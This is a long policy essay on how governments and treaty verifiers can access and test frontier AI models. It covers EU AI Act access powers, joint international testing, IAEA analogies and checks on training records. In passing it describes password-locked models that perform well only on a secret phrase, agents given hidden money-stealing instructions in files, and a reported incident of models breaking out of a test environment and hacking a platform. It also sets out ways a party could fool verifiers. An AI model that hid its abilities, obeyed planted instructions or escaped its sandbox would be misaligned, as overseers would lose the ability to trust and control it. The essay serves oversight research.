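While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. The British government took a similar position on model access in 2023, when it concluded that a chat interface would be enough for the tests it had in mind. But in January 2025 Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute's access was too limited for some experiments, which only the developers could run.

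Queries are more useful than Google's remark suggests. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks without any reported access to activations. When an agent breaks into a practice server, the break-in itself demonstrates the capability, and testers gain little by inspecting the model's internals. Testers can also get some of the benefit of white-box methods by developing an attack on an open model and trying it on a closed one. This approach produced several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Outside attackers usually have only query access to a closed model too.

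These points apply mainly to finding dangers. The case for deeper access is strongest when testers find nothing and must decide how strongly that suggests the model is safe. For example, a team that could only prompt the model would have mistakenly reported that representation rerouting had removed the dangerous knowledge.

When a developer cooperates, fine-tuning may add less to a test than the experiments by Che and colleagues suggest, because those experiments used models from which someone had tried to remove knowledge. The developer can give testers a version from before the removal, along with a helpful-only version, and testers can then measure the model's ability with ordinary questions.

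That shortcut fails if the developer hands over a version it has trained to do badly. Researchers study this problem with "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase that a tester has almost no chance of guessing. Fine-tuning on correct answers can bring out the ability without the phrase, because it trains the model to answer well whether or not the phrase is there. Testers who trust the developer can often manage with queries and a helpful-only version, but those who suspect it of hiding something need to be able to train the model themselves.

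## What other governments obtained

Few governments have a leading AI developer in their country, so most have less influence over these developers than the United States does. They can still test any model whose weights are public, and several have done so together since 2024. The European Union has passed a law that lets its executive, the European Commission, demand access to closed models.

### One model, three sets of scores

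The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Before its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights that anyone can download. They used public tests that they knew were probably too easy for it, because they mainly wanted to learn how to test a model together. The results below come from the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

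| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before correction | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The British and American margins of error in mathematics were only about half a point, so chance could not explain Singapore's low first score. The three institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to their limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that picked the final answer out of its text. For example, if a model reaches its limit just before it states the answer, the software marks the problem wrong.

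The gap in reading comprehension came from deliberate choices. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall R (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An answer that contains everything it should but is half padding has P = 0.5 and R = 1, and scores about 0.67. The American testers had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions. The British and Singaporean testers used basic instructions and did not have the model write out its reasoning.

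The three reading scores would cause trouble under a treaty, even though none of them is wrong. If the parties had banned models that score above 80, the American institute would have found a violation and the other two would not. The parties would therefore have to agree on the instructions, limits and scoring software as well as the threshold. But if they fix all of this in advance, a party that knows the exact test can train its model to score just below the threshold. The institutes settled their disagreement over mathematics by opening their code and logs to one another, which rival states may be unwilling to do.

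### Ten languages, then agents

The network's next exercise compared safeguards in ten languages, including English, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. The other members mainly contributed translators and native speakers, who translated more than 6,000 prompts and judged the models' answers. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, and neither needed a developer's permission because the models' weights were public.

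Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the share of acceptable answers within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. These figures come from one run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

The network tested agents in a third exercise and published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. Singapore led separate tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, identify the two agents in those tests only as a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight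 one.

Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The closed model behaved safely in 46 percent of tasks on average and the open one in 23 percent. Testers needed only black-box access to run these tests.

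Here the main disagreement was over what counted as a failure. Two other AI models judged the results alongside human reviewers. Depending on the language, the larger model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the smaller one's on 23 to 41 percent. When an agent started on a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, the human reviewers failed it for going along that far, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with one another.

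South Korea changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect. It also found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, although one large model did worse on fraud than the smaller model in the same family. France rewrote the instructions for the AI judge. Under the original instructions, the judge had to work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew.

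An inspectorate could expect similar arguments. In a hacking test, evaluators can tell whether the agent broke in by checking whether it found a hidden flag, but they have no comparable way to establish whether an agent behaved acceptably.

The published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises do not include the United States, which had helped lead the pilot. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it completed its first guidance document in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics as choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping records. Such guidance helps governments test models they already have access to, but doesn't help them get that access.

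### What open weights leave out

A government that downloads a model's weights gets most of what closed developers withhold. It can read the activations, compute gradients, fine-tune the model and keep testing for years without showing the developer its questions. It can also do this with a rival's model. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

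The main practical limit is computing power. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 used in the language exercise takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on one. Testers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, but the network lists this among the choices that may change a test's results.

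Even with unlimited computing power, testers could not read a model's history from its weights. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the computing used in training is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Anyone with the file can count N, but the file does not record D. For a model with 405 billion weights, training on 1 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well within the limit. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than three times the limit. Both runs produce a file of the same size.

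A model's ability gives some indication of how much computing was used to train it, because more training usually produces a better model. But a developer with cleaner data, or one that trains on a stronger model's answers, can reach the same ability with less computing. Testers can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data by getting the model to reproduce it, though the text may have been in the data even if the model cannot reproduce it.

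The public file also does not show whether the developer kept a stronger model for itself. To check how a party trained its models, a verifier would need training records as well as weights.

### Closed models before release

The joint exercises provide no evidence that Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada or France has tested a closed model before its release. The pilot and the language exercise used models with public weights, and the closed model in the agent exercise was not named. Any of these governments may still have a separate arrangement with a developer, which could be confidential, as the American memoranda of 2024 were.

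Two institutes have published general advice that touches on access. France's institute, INESIA, says evaluators may have too little access, time, computing or expertise. It recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if they turn something up. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as jailbreaks. The advice doesn't show what access either institute has had.

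In September 2026, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 after negotiations between the EU and the company. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. UK AISI had tested the same model in April, before that release.

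An EU spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access and did not mention a legal order. By then the Commission had held the power to demand access for more than five weeks.

### The power to demand access

That power comes from the EU's AI Act, which calls a company that develops a model and offers it in Europe a "provider". Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a provider's model to check whether the provider is following the law, if the documents the Office has already requested are not enough. It may also do so to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the board that represents the member states.

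The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to give its reasons and a deadline, and state the fine for refusing. The AI Office may first talk to the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 does not mention weights. Detailed rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 do. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include:

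- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This covers at least as much of the model as AL3, the deepest level in the scheme by Charnock and colleagues. The request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand full access to answer a narrow question. The rules also refer to "access to model weights" but do not specify whether the Commission may take a copy.

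The Commission can also order a provider to switch off any logging that would record its tests, and can fine the provider if it discovers that the logging continued. British testers had to rely on a promise about logs in 2023.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and a provider can object to an expert who lacks independence or skill. These rules may make qualified experts hard to appoint, since many people with experience testing advanced models got it by working with the developers.

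Access of this kind also carries risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after a test has ended. The paper covers private evaluators but not regulators, though a thief could use a regulator's login just as easily.

### What the Commission has done so far

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but left the date for Article 92 unchanged. The detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August.

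The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

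These were requests for documents under Article 91, which is the usual first step. None of these accounts mentions a formal demand for access to a model under Article 92, although the Commission could have made one without announcing it. The Commission could make a demand based on suspected non-compliance only after the documents proved insufficient.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for giving false or incomplete information. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has powers like these, although the US government achieved a similar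 effect with export controls in June 2026.

The Commission has few people to enforce the EU AI Act. The unit responsible has 36 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a request in August. An evaluation using weights and source code would need several specialists for weeks.

### The Code of Practice

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act covers testers the Commission sends. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers outside testers a developer brings in for its own risk assessment. Developers that sign the code agree to give these testers "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. Developers that don't sign must meet their duties under the Act another way.

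The Code does not define "appropriate" in detail, but it accepts "best practice" as one standard. A developer could argue that plain queries are best practice because most testers have received nothing more. The standard would then rise only when developers chose to offer more. The scheme by Charnock and colleagues partly supports this argument, because it also matches best practice to black-box access, though with extras such as a helpful-only version of the model. The industry standard AEF-1 is no clearer than the Code, since it requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the testers are assessing.

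The Code is more specific about time, giving a figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI's shorter testing periods do not prove a breach, because the figure covers only most evaluations and UK AISI was testing under a separate British arrangement. The Commission's rules for its own evaluations set no maximum period, unlike the American framework of 2026.

### Where the powers end

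The Commission's powers over a single model come close to those of an inspector, provided it knows the model exists. It can ask for the weights and the code, choose its own testers, keep its questions secret and punish a refusal.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers. The threat of fines also discourages incomplete answers, but Article 92 gives the Commission no right to search a company for undisclosed models.

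Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. But the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are probably the ones that parties to a treaty would worry about most.

The threat of losing the European market gives a developer that earns much of its income there strong reasons to hand over what the Commission asks for. A state laboratory with no European customers has almost no reason to comply, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from it. Even a recall would apply only within the EU, so the developer could go on using and improving the model elsewhere.

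Territory is the hardest limit to get around. The rules allow access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but much of the infrastructure for the leading closed models is in the United States. The Commission can order a company to open a connection to it, but cannot send officials into an American data centre without American consent. The US government could also use export controls to stop the company from complying with the order. The access rules mention only the computers that host a model, and a developer may have trained it elsewhere.

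## What a treaty verifier would have to establish

The European Commission can demand access to almost everything inside a model it knows about, but it has no right to search for unreported models. Nuclear inspectors found a similar gap in 1991, and the distinction they drew afterwards is useful for AI too.

### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it is held. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to list.

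For about 20 years, inspectors mostly checked correctness. *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (Rockwood, 2014) explains that they concentrated on declared material at declared sites and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general at the time, later compared the old approach to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

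In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA (2022) now tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. If it finds no sign of any of these, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

Checking for undeclared material takes a long time even with good access. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. The IAEA reached a conclusion covering both declared and undeclared material for only 75 of them. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The agency acknowledges that it can never give absolute assurance.

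Lawyers still argue over whether the IAEA always had the right to check that states' declarations were complete. Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office for 28 years, says the basic agreements always included that right. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this a revisionist reading that arose after the Gulf War. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the same argument by explicitly including a right to look for undeclared activity.

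Completeness would probably be harder to check for AI than for nuclear material. Handling uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab years later, whereas a training run leaves mainly files, which the owner can delete.

### A hypothetical treaty

Suppose a group of states agrees on two rules. Each party must declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations in advance and get it approved. A party may release a declared model only after the model has passed an agreed test. These rules are an illustration, not a proposal, and they leave out much that a real treaty would need, such as penalties.

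The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a convenient round number. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training that year's most powerful models took roughly that many, and developers have since used far more. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Developing such methods can take little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed around 10²¹ operations to develop, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

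The parties would have to define a training run to include all the training behind a model's weights. If they counted each run separately, a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, call the result a finished model and begin a "new" run from it. The parties would also need to decide whether to count the computing a model uses to generate its own practice answers.

Timing matters too. The IAEA estimates how quickly a state could turn each kind of material into bomb components, from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium, and plans its inspections accordingly. A similar estimate is possible for training. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes

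10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

The run lasts more than nine months with 1,000 chips, a month with 10,000, and three days with 100,000. A verifier who visits once a year could easily miss it and would then have to reconstruct it from records.

### Five claims to check

A party that says it has kept the treaty is making several claims. The table lists what a verifier would need to check each one.

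| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Access the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run used the computing stated | Training records that the verifier can partly recompute, and that match the time the chips were busy | Training records, code and data; measurements or logs from the data centre |
| The tested model came from that run | A series of checkpoints leading from the start of the run to the tested weights | The checkpoints, the code and the tested weights, at least in a form the verifier can compare |
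| The model in use is the one tested | A match between the tested weights and those loaded on the servers, repeated without warning | The servers, or secure hardware that reports what they are running |
| Its safeguards are switched on | The filters and settings in force for every group of users | The software that serves the model, its settings and logs; ordinary user accounts |
| No other large run took place | A full account of chip use at known sites, and a search for chips elsewhere | Data centres, chip sales records, staff and intelligence |

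The first four claims are about correctness and the last is about completeness. The list includes safeguards because the agreed test would cover the model together with its safeguards. A party that switched them off after the test would be using an untested system.

A verifier can account for every chip at the sites it knows about, but it can only keep looking for signs of other sites, so it cannot settle the last claim.

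Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar list by adapting an IAEA framework. In their scheme, a verifier checks that declared uses of chips are accurate, that the declared models and data meet the rules, that declared data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody has hidden a large collection of chips. If all four hold, the only large violation possible is one assembled from several smaller ones. For example, a party might do half of a forbidden run on spare time in a declared data centre and half at a secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the thresholds for the individual checks to catch such cases.

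A party that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to evade. Suppose a verifier would catch a false statement about computing 95 percent of the time and a swapped model 90 percent of the time, but a secret training run only 20 percent of the time. The chance of catching a cheat who knows these rates is then about 20 percent. Raising either of the two higher rates would not change that, so better tests of declared models would do little for a treaty if the verifier usually misses undeclared ones.

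### Why a good test result can hide a breach

Suppose a party gets approval for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and secretly uses 5 × 10²⁵. It gives the testers a weaker model from the previous year, which passes. At release, it puts the stronger model on its servers and turns off the filters for its own security services. It also trains another model in an undeclared data centre. All five claims are false, yet the testers could have published an accurate score for the model they were given.

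Of these breaches, queries would be most useful for detecting failed safeguards. If an ordinary account gets detailed help with a weapon, the safeguards have failed for that account, whatever the party has declared. But a refusal shows only how the model responded to one account at one moment, and the operator can apply different settings to other users.

Queries can sometimes expose a swapped model too. If the public model's answers clearly differ from the tested model's, the party would have to explain why. Suppose the operator sends a random 1 percent of requests to a different model. A tester needs about 300 requests for a 95 percent chance of reaching it, and must still notice that the answer is unusual. If the operator instead reserves the different model for army accounts, a tester with civilian accounts will never reach it.

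Querying a model reveals even less than examining its weights about its origin and the computing used to produce it. Queries to a declared model can at most raise a suspicion of undeclared runs. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that the developer's declared work does not explain, which would give a verifier reason to investigate. But the verifier could not test a secret model that a party kept off the market.

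Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the best case for query access. They argue that auditors should always have at least this much, because the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently. An auditor therefore cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training records alone. A treaty verifier also cannot reliably infer a model's training from its behaviour, since many different training histories can lead to the same behaviour.

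Cen and Alur also write that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. This assumption is reasonable when a city audits a hiring tool and the company runs the same tool for everyone. A treaty verifier cannot assume this, because a party might run one system for the verifier and another for itself.

They compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption determines who has to prove what. If the treaty presumes that parties comply, a party that reveals little will appear compliant. The IAEA does not presume that a state's declarations are complete, and it withholds its full conclusion until it has finished its evaluation. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

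### Two ways to group the methods

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation they need. States can use five without the suspected state's consent: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require that state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, tracking chips' locations and having chips report forbidden uses, depend on agreements about how companies make the hardware.

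Baker and colleagues group methods into six "layers" by where the evidence comes from. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to intercept the data that passes between them and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is supposed to cover all four of their checks alone, so a verifier who uses several has some protection if one fails.

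The same method can therefore look quite different in the two schemes:

| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usable without consent | A supplement, not robust enough to be a layer |
| Measuring power | Usable without consent, from data on the electricity grid | Part of a layer, with sensors inside the data centre |
| Whistleblowers | Usable without consent | A layer |
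| Interviews with staff | Part of an inspection that needs consent | A layer |
| Visits to data centres | Need consent | Support for the layers, such as checking that chips have not moved |
| Features built into chips | Need an agreement on hardware | A layer |

Wasil and colleagues' grouping is more useful than Baker and colleagues' list of checks for predicting what a verifier could still do after a party stopped cooperating. But Wasil and colleagues deal only with unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and leave methods for checking deployment and agreed tests to future work. Their developer inspections could check some of this, but the scheme has no complete method for establishing that the model in use is the one tested. Baker and colleagues do cover deployment, and their list makes it easier to see whether a treaty has left out a check.

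Both schemes eventually need consent. Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods that need no permission, but they point out that a state could stop its employees from contacting the verifier. They propose regular in-person interviews, which the state would have to allow.

The six layers may also be less independent than they look. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, a cheat would escape all three only 12.5 percent of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and make foreign spies' work harder. The hardware-based layers would not share this weakness, but Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around them until researchers solve several difficult problems.

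### The case for a treaty with little access

A more modest treaty could do without most of this access. The parties would publish their declarations and test reports, watch one another with satellites and spies, and protect anyone who reported a violation. Nobody would hand over weights or let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, concludes from the history of arms control that rules based on AI's capabilities are most feasible with less intensive verification. Treaties on lower-risk weapons often rely on monitoring requirements and similar provisions, and demand less openness than treaties on the most dangerous weapons. An earlier post from the Centre describes the evidence, a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. This pattern is a weaker argument for giving verifiers little access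 if governments come to see advanced AI as a high-risk weapon.

Starting this way has practical advantages. Whistleblower programmes and intelligence need no new technology, while Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research. A treaty that requires little access also exposes fewer secrets, so more states might sign it. There is also a precedent in SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, which had no on-site inspections. Like later treaties, it relied on each side's own means of observation and forbade interference with them.

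Whistleblowers could expose a large project that violates the treaty. If each of 500 people who know about a violation has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Governments could make reporting more likely by offering rewards. Scher points to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that people working on a secret project may be frightened of what they are building.

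If 20 people know, the same calculation gives only an 18 percent chance. A state could also choose staff who are much less likely to talk than average. AI makes small teams more plausible, because companies already use AI systems for a growing share of their research, and those systems may not report whoever uses them.

Satellites can show a data centre but may not reveal what it is computing. A run of 10²⁵ operations, which the hypothetical treaty forbids, would take 10,000 H100 chips a month. The chips would draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If a party built a new site for the run, foreign analysts might spot it from its heat, power lines or chip imports, though Wasil and colleagues note that the party could put it underground or inside a power plant. If the party used a known 500-megawatt data centre, the run would account for less than 3 percent of the site's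 power, so analysts could watch the building without detecting the run.

A higher threshold would solve only part of this problem. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need 100,000 such chips for more than nine months and about 140 megawatts of power, which is much harder to hide at a secret site. But the run would still fit inside the largest declared data centres. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, most chips that run AI models can also train them. A party could therefore claim that its chips were answering customers' questions, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

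Intelligence can also be wrong, or impossible to share. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the spy, and other parties may then doubt the accusation. In 2003 the American and British governments cited intelligence that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors had looked for signs that the nuclear programme had resumed and found none, and Rockwood notes that they turned out to be right. Access gave the inspectors evidence to support Iraq's denial, but the two governments did not accept their findings.

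Verifiers with little access could therefore catch a party that released a model without testing it, built a huge new data centre or employed hundreds of people on a forbidden project. They would struggle to detect a training run reported as smaller than it was, a substituted model, or filters turned off for a government's own use. Whether states could accept that depends on how much a party could gain by cheating. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that some arms agreements rest partly on both sides remaining vulnerable to each other, and that a race for AI might instead give the winner a lasting monopoly. Governments that believe this may not accept even a small chance of missing a secret run. They could more easily accept some chance of missing a violation in a treaty on safeguards for public products, because cheating would bring little advantage and outsiders could test the products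 themselves.

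## Checking a declared model: weights, training records and code

Satellites and queries to the model would seldom reveal that a party to the hypothetical treaty had understated a training run or swapped a model after its test. A verifier has a better chance of detecting this if the developer keeps a detailed training record, because the verifier can then recompute small parts of the training and compare the results with the record.

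In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for checking large training runs. The developer saves the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, and reports short fingerprints of these files before it knows which parts the verifier will examine. The verifier later picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether it gets the same weights.

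The idea of replaying training comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which dealt with disputes over who had trained a model. Someone who steals a model gains nothing by forging its training record if the forgery costs more than training a model. A treaty needs a stronger guarantee, because a state hiding a violation might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training.

### Commitments

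To commit to a file, the developer runs it through a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The developer gives the string to the verifier and keeps the file. If the developer later has to hand over the file, the verifier hashes it and compares the strings.

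A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the developer committed to it. The developer could have committed to a false record, so the verifier still has to test what the record contains.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training, shows what a usable record includes. It divides the training run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the developer saves the weights at the start and end, the order in which the model received the data, and the state of the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the weights). The optimiser usually keeps running averages of past gradients, so a verifier who has only the weights cannot repeat the next step correctly.

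The developer can send the verifier one hash in place of thousands by arranging them in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. The verifier stores the root. With 10,000 checkpoints the tree has 14 levels, so the developer can prove that a particular checkpoint belongs to the record by supplying 14 other hashes.

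The developer must not be able to predict which segments the verifier will check, or it could do honest work only on those. *SciCheck* therefore selects them using a random number generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

### Replaying random segments

A replay then works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the record as training proceeds.
2. The verifier draws some segments at random.
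3. The developer hands over the files for those segments, and the verifier checks them against the commitments.
4. The verifier loads each starting checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the recorded end of the segment.

Suppose a party declares a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, the run took about

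6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the treaty's limit of 10²⁵. The developer has divided the run into 10,000 equal segments of a billion tokens each. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier replays n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen replays include at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Those replays repeat 0.6 percent of the training. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, the original run takes 10,000 chips about 17 days, and the 60 replays take 100 chips about ten days, which a modest inspectorate could manage.

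If only 0.1 percent of the segments are false, the same formula gives about 3,000 replays, or 30 percent of the training compute. (The formula allows the verifier to draw a segment twice, and a verifier who never repeats one needs about 2,600.) An inspectorate that checked several developers this thoroughly would need a data centre comparable to theirs.

Storing the checkpoints is expensive too. At two bytes per weight, one copy of this model takes up 200 gigabytes and 10,000 copies take up 2 petabytes. The optimiser's state makes each checkpoint several times larger. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by having the verifier draw segments after each epoch, or pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the rest. Developers may train large language models on most of their data only once, so a treaty would have to set periods shorter than an epoch. If it divided the example run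 into 100 periods, the developer would need to store only about 100 segments at a time, plus those already drawn. But a verifier who became suspicious later could not check the deleted segments.

### Forged records

Random replay is unlikely to catch a developer that needs only one false segment. Suppose the developer secretly trains a powerful model with far more computing than the treaty allows, and also starts a smaller, honest run. It then reports the early checkpoints of the small run followed by the late checkpoints of the secret one. Every segment in the record replays correctly except the one where the two runs join, and 60 random replays have a 0.6 percent chance of including it.

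In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe joining two separate training runs and presenting them as one as a gluing attack. Separate runs usually end up with very different weights, so the weights change much more across the join than in the segments around it. The verifier can look for the join by measuring the change in every segment and replaying the segments with the largest changes first.

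The developer might respond by inventing intermediate checkpoints, each a weighted average of the two models, so that no single step looks large. Choi and colleagues catch this with a test of what the model remembers. A model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure the advantage for a piece of text d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d,

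where the loss is the model's prediction error. In an honest record, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. The averaged checkpoints lack this jump because nobody produced them by training on the declared data.

Testing 1 percent of the data in every segment this way takes about 1.3 percent of the compute used for the training run. That is more compute than the 60 replays in the example, but it covers all 10,000 segments. In experiments, mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the test exposed both glued and averaged records. It also gave a warning when the developer had skipped data it claimed to have used. If the developer deletes checkpoints as it goes, the verifier has to run this test before each deletion.

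Extra data is harder to detect because the verifier cannot test the model's memory of text the verifier does not know about. Choi and colleagues added extra text to a segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind or 5 percent more from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Either addition changed the weights by a suspicious amount, and replaying the segment confirmed the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments or a small direct edit to the weights.

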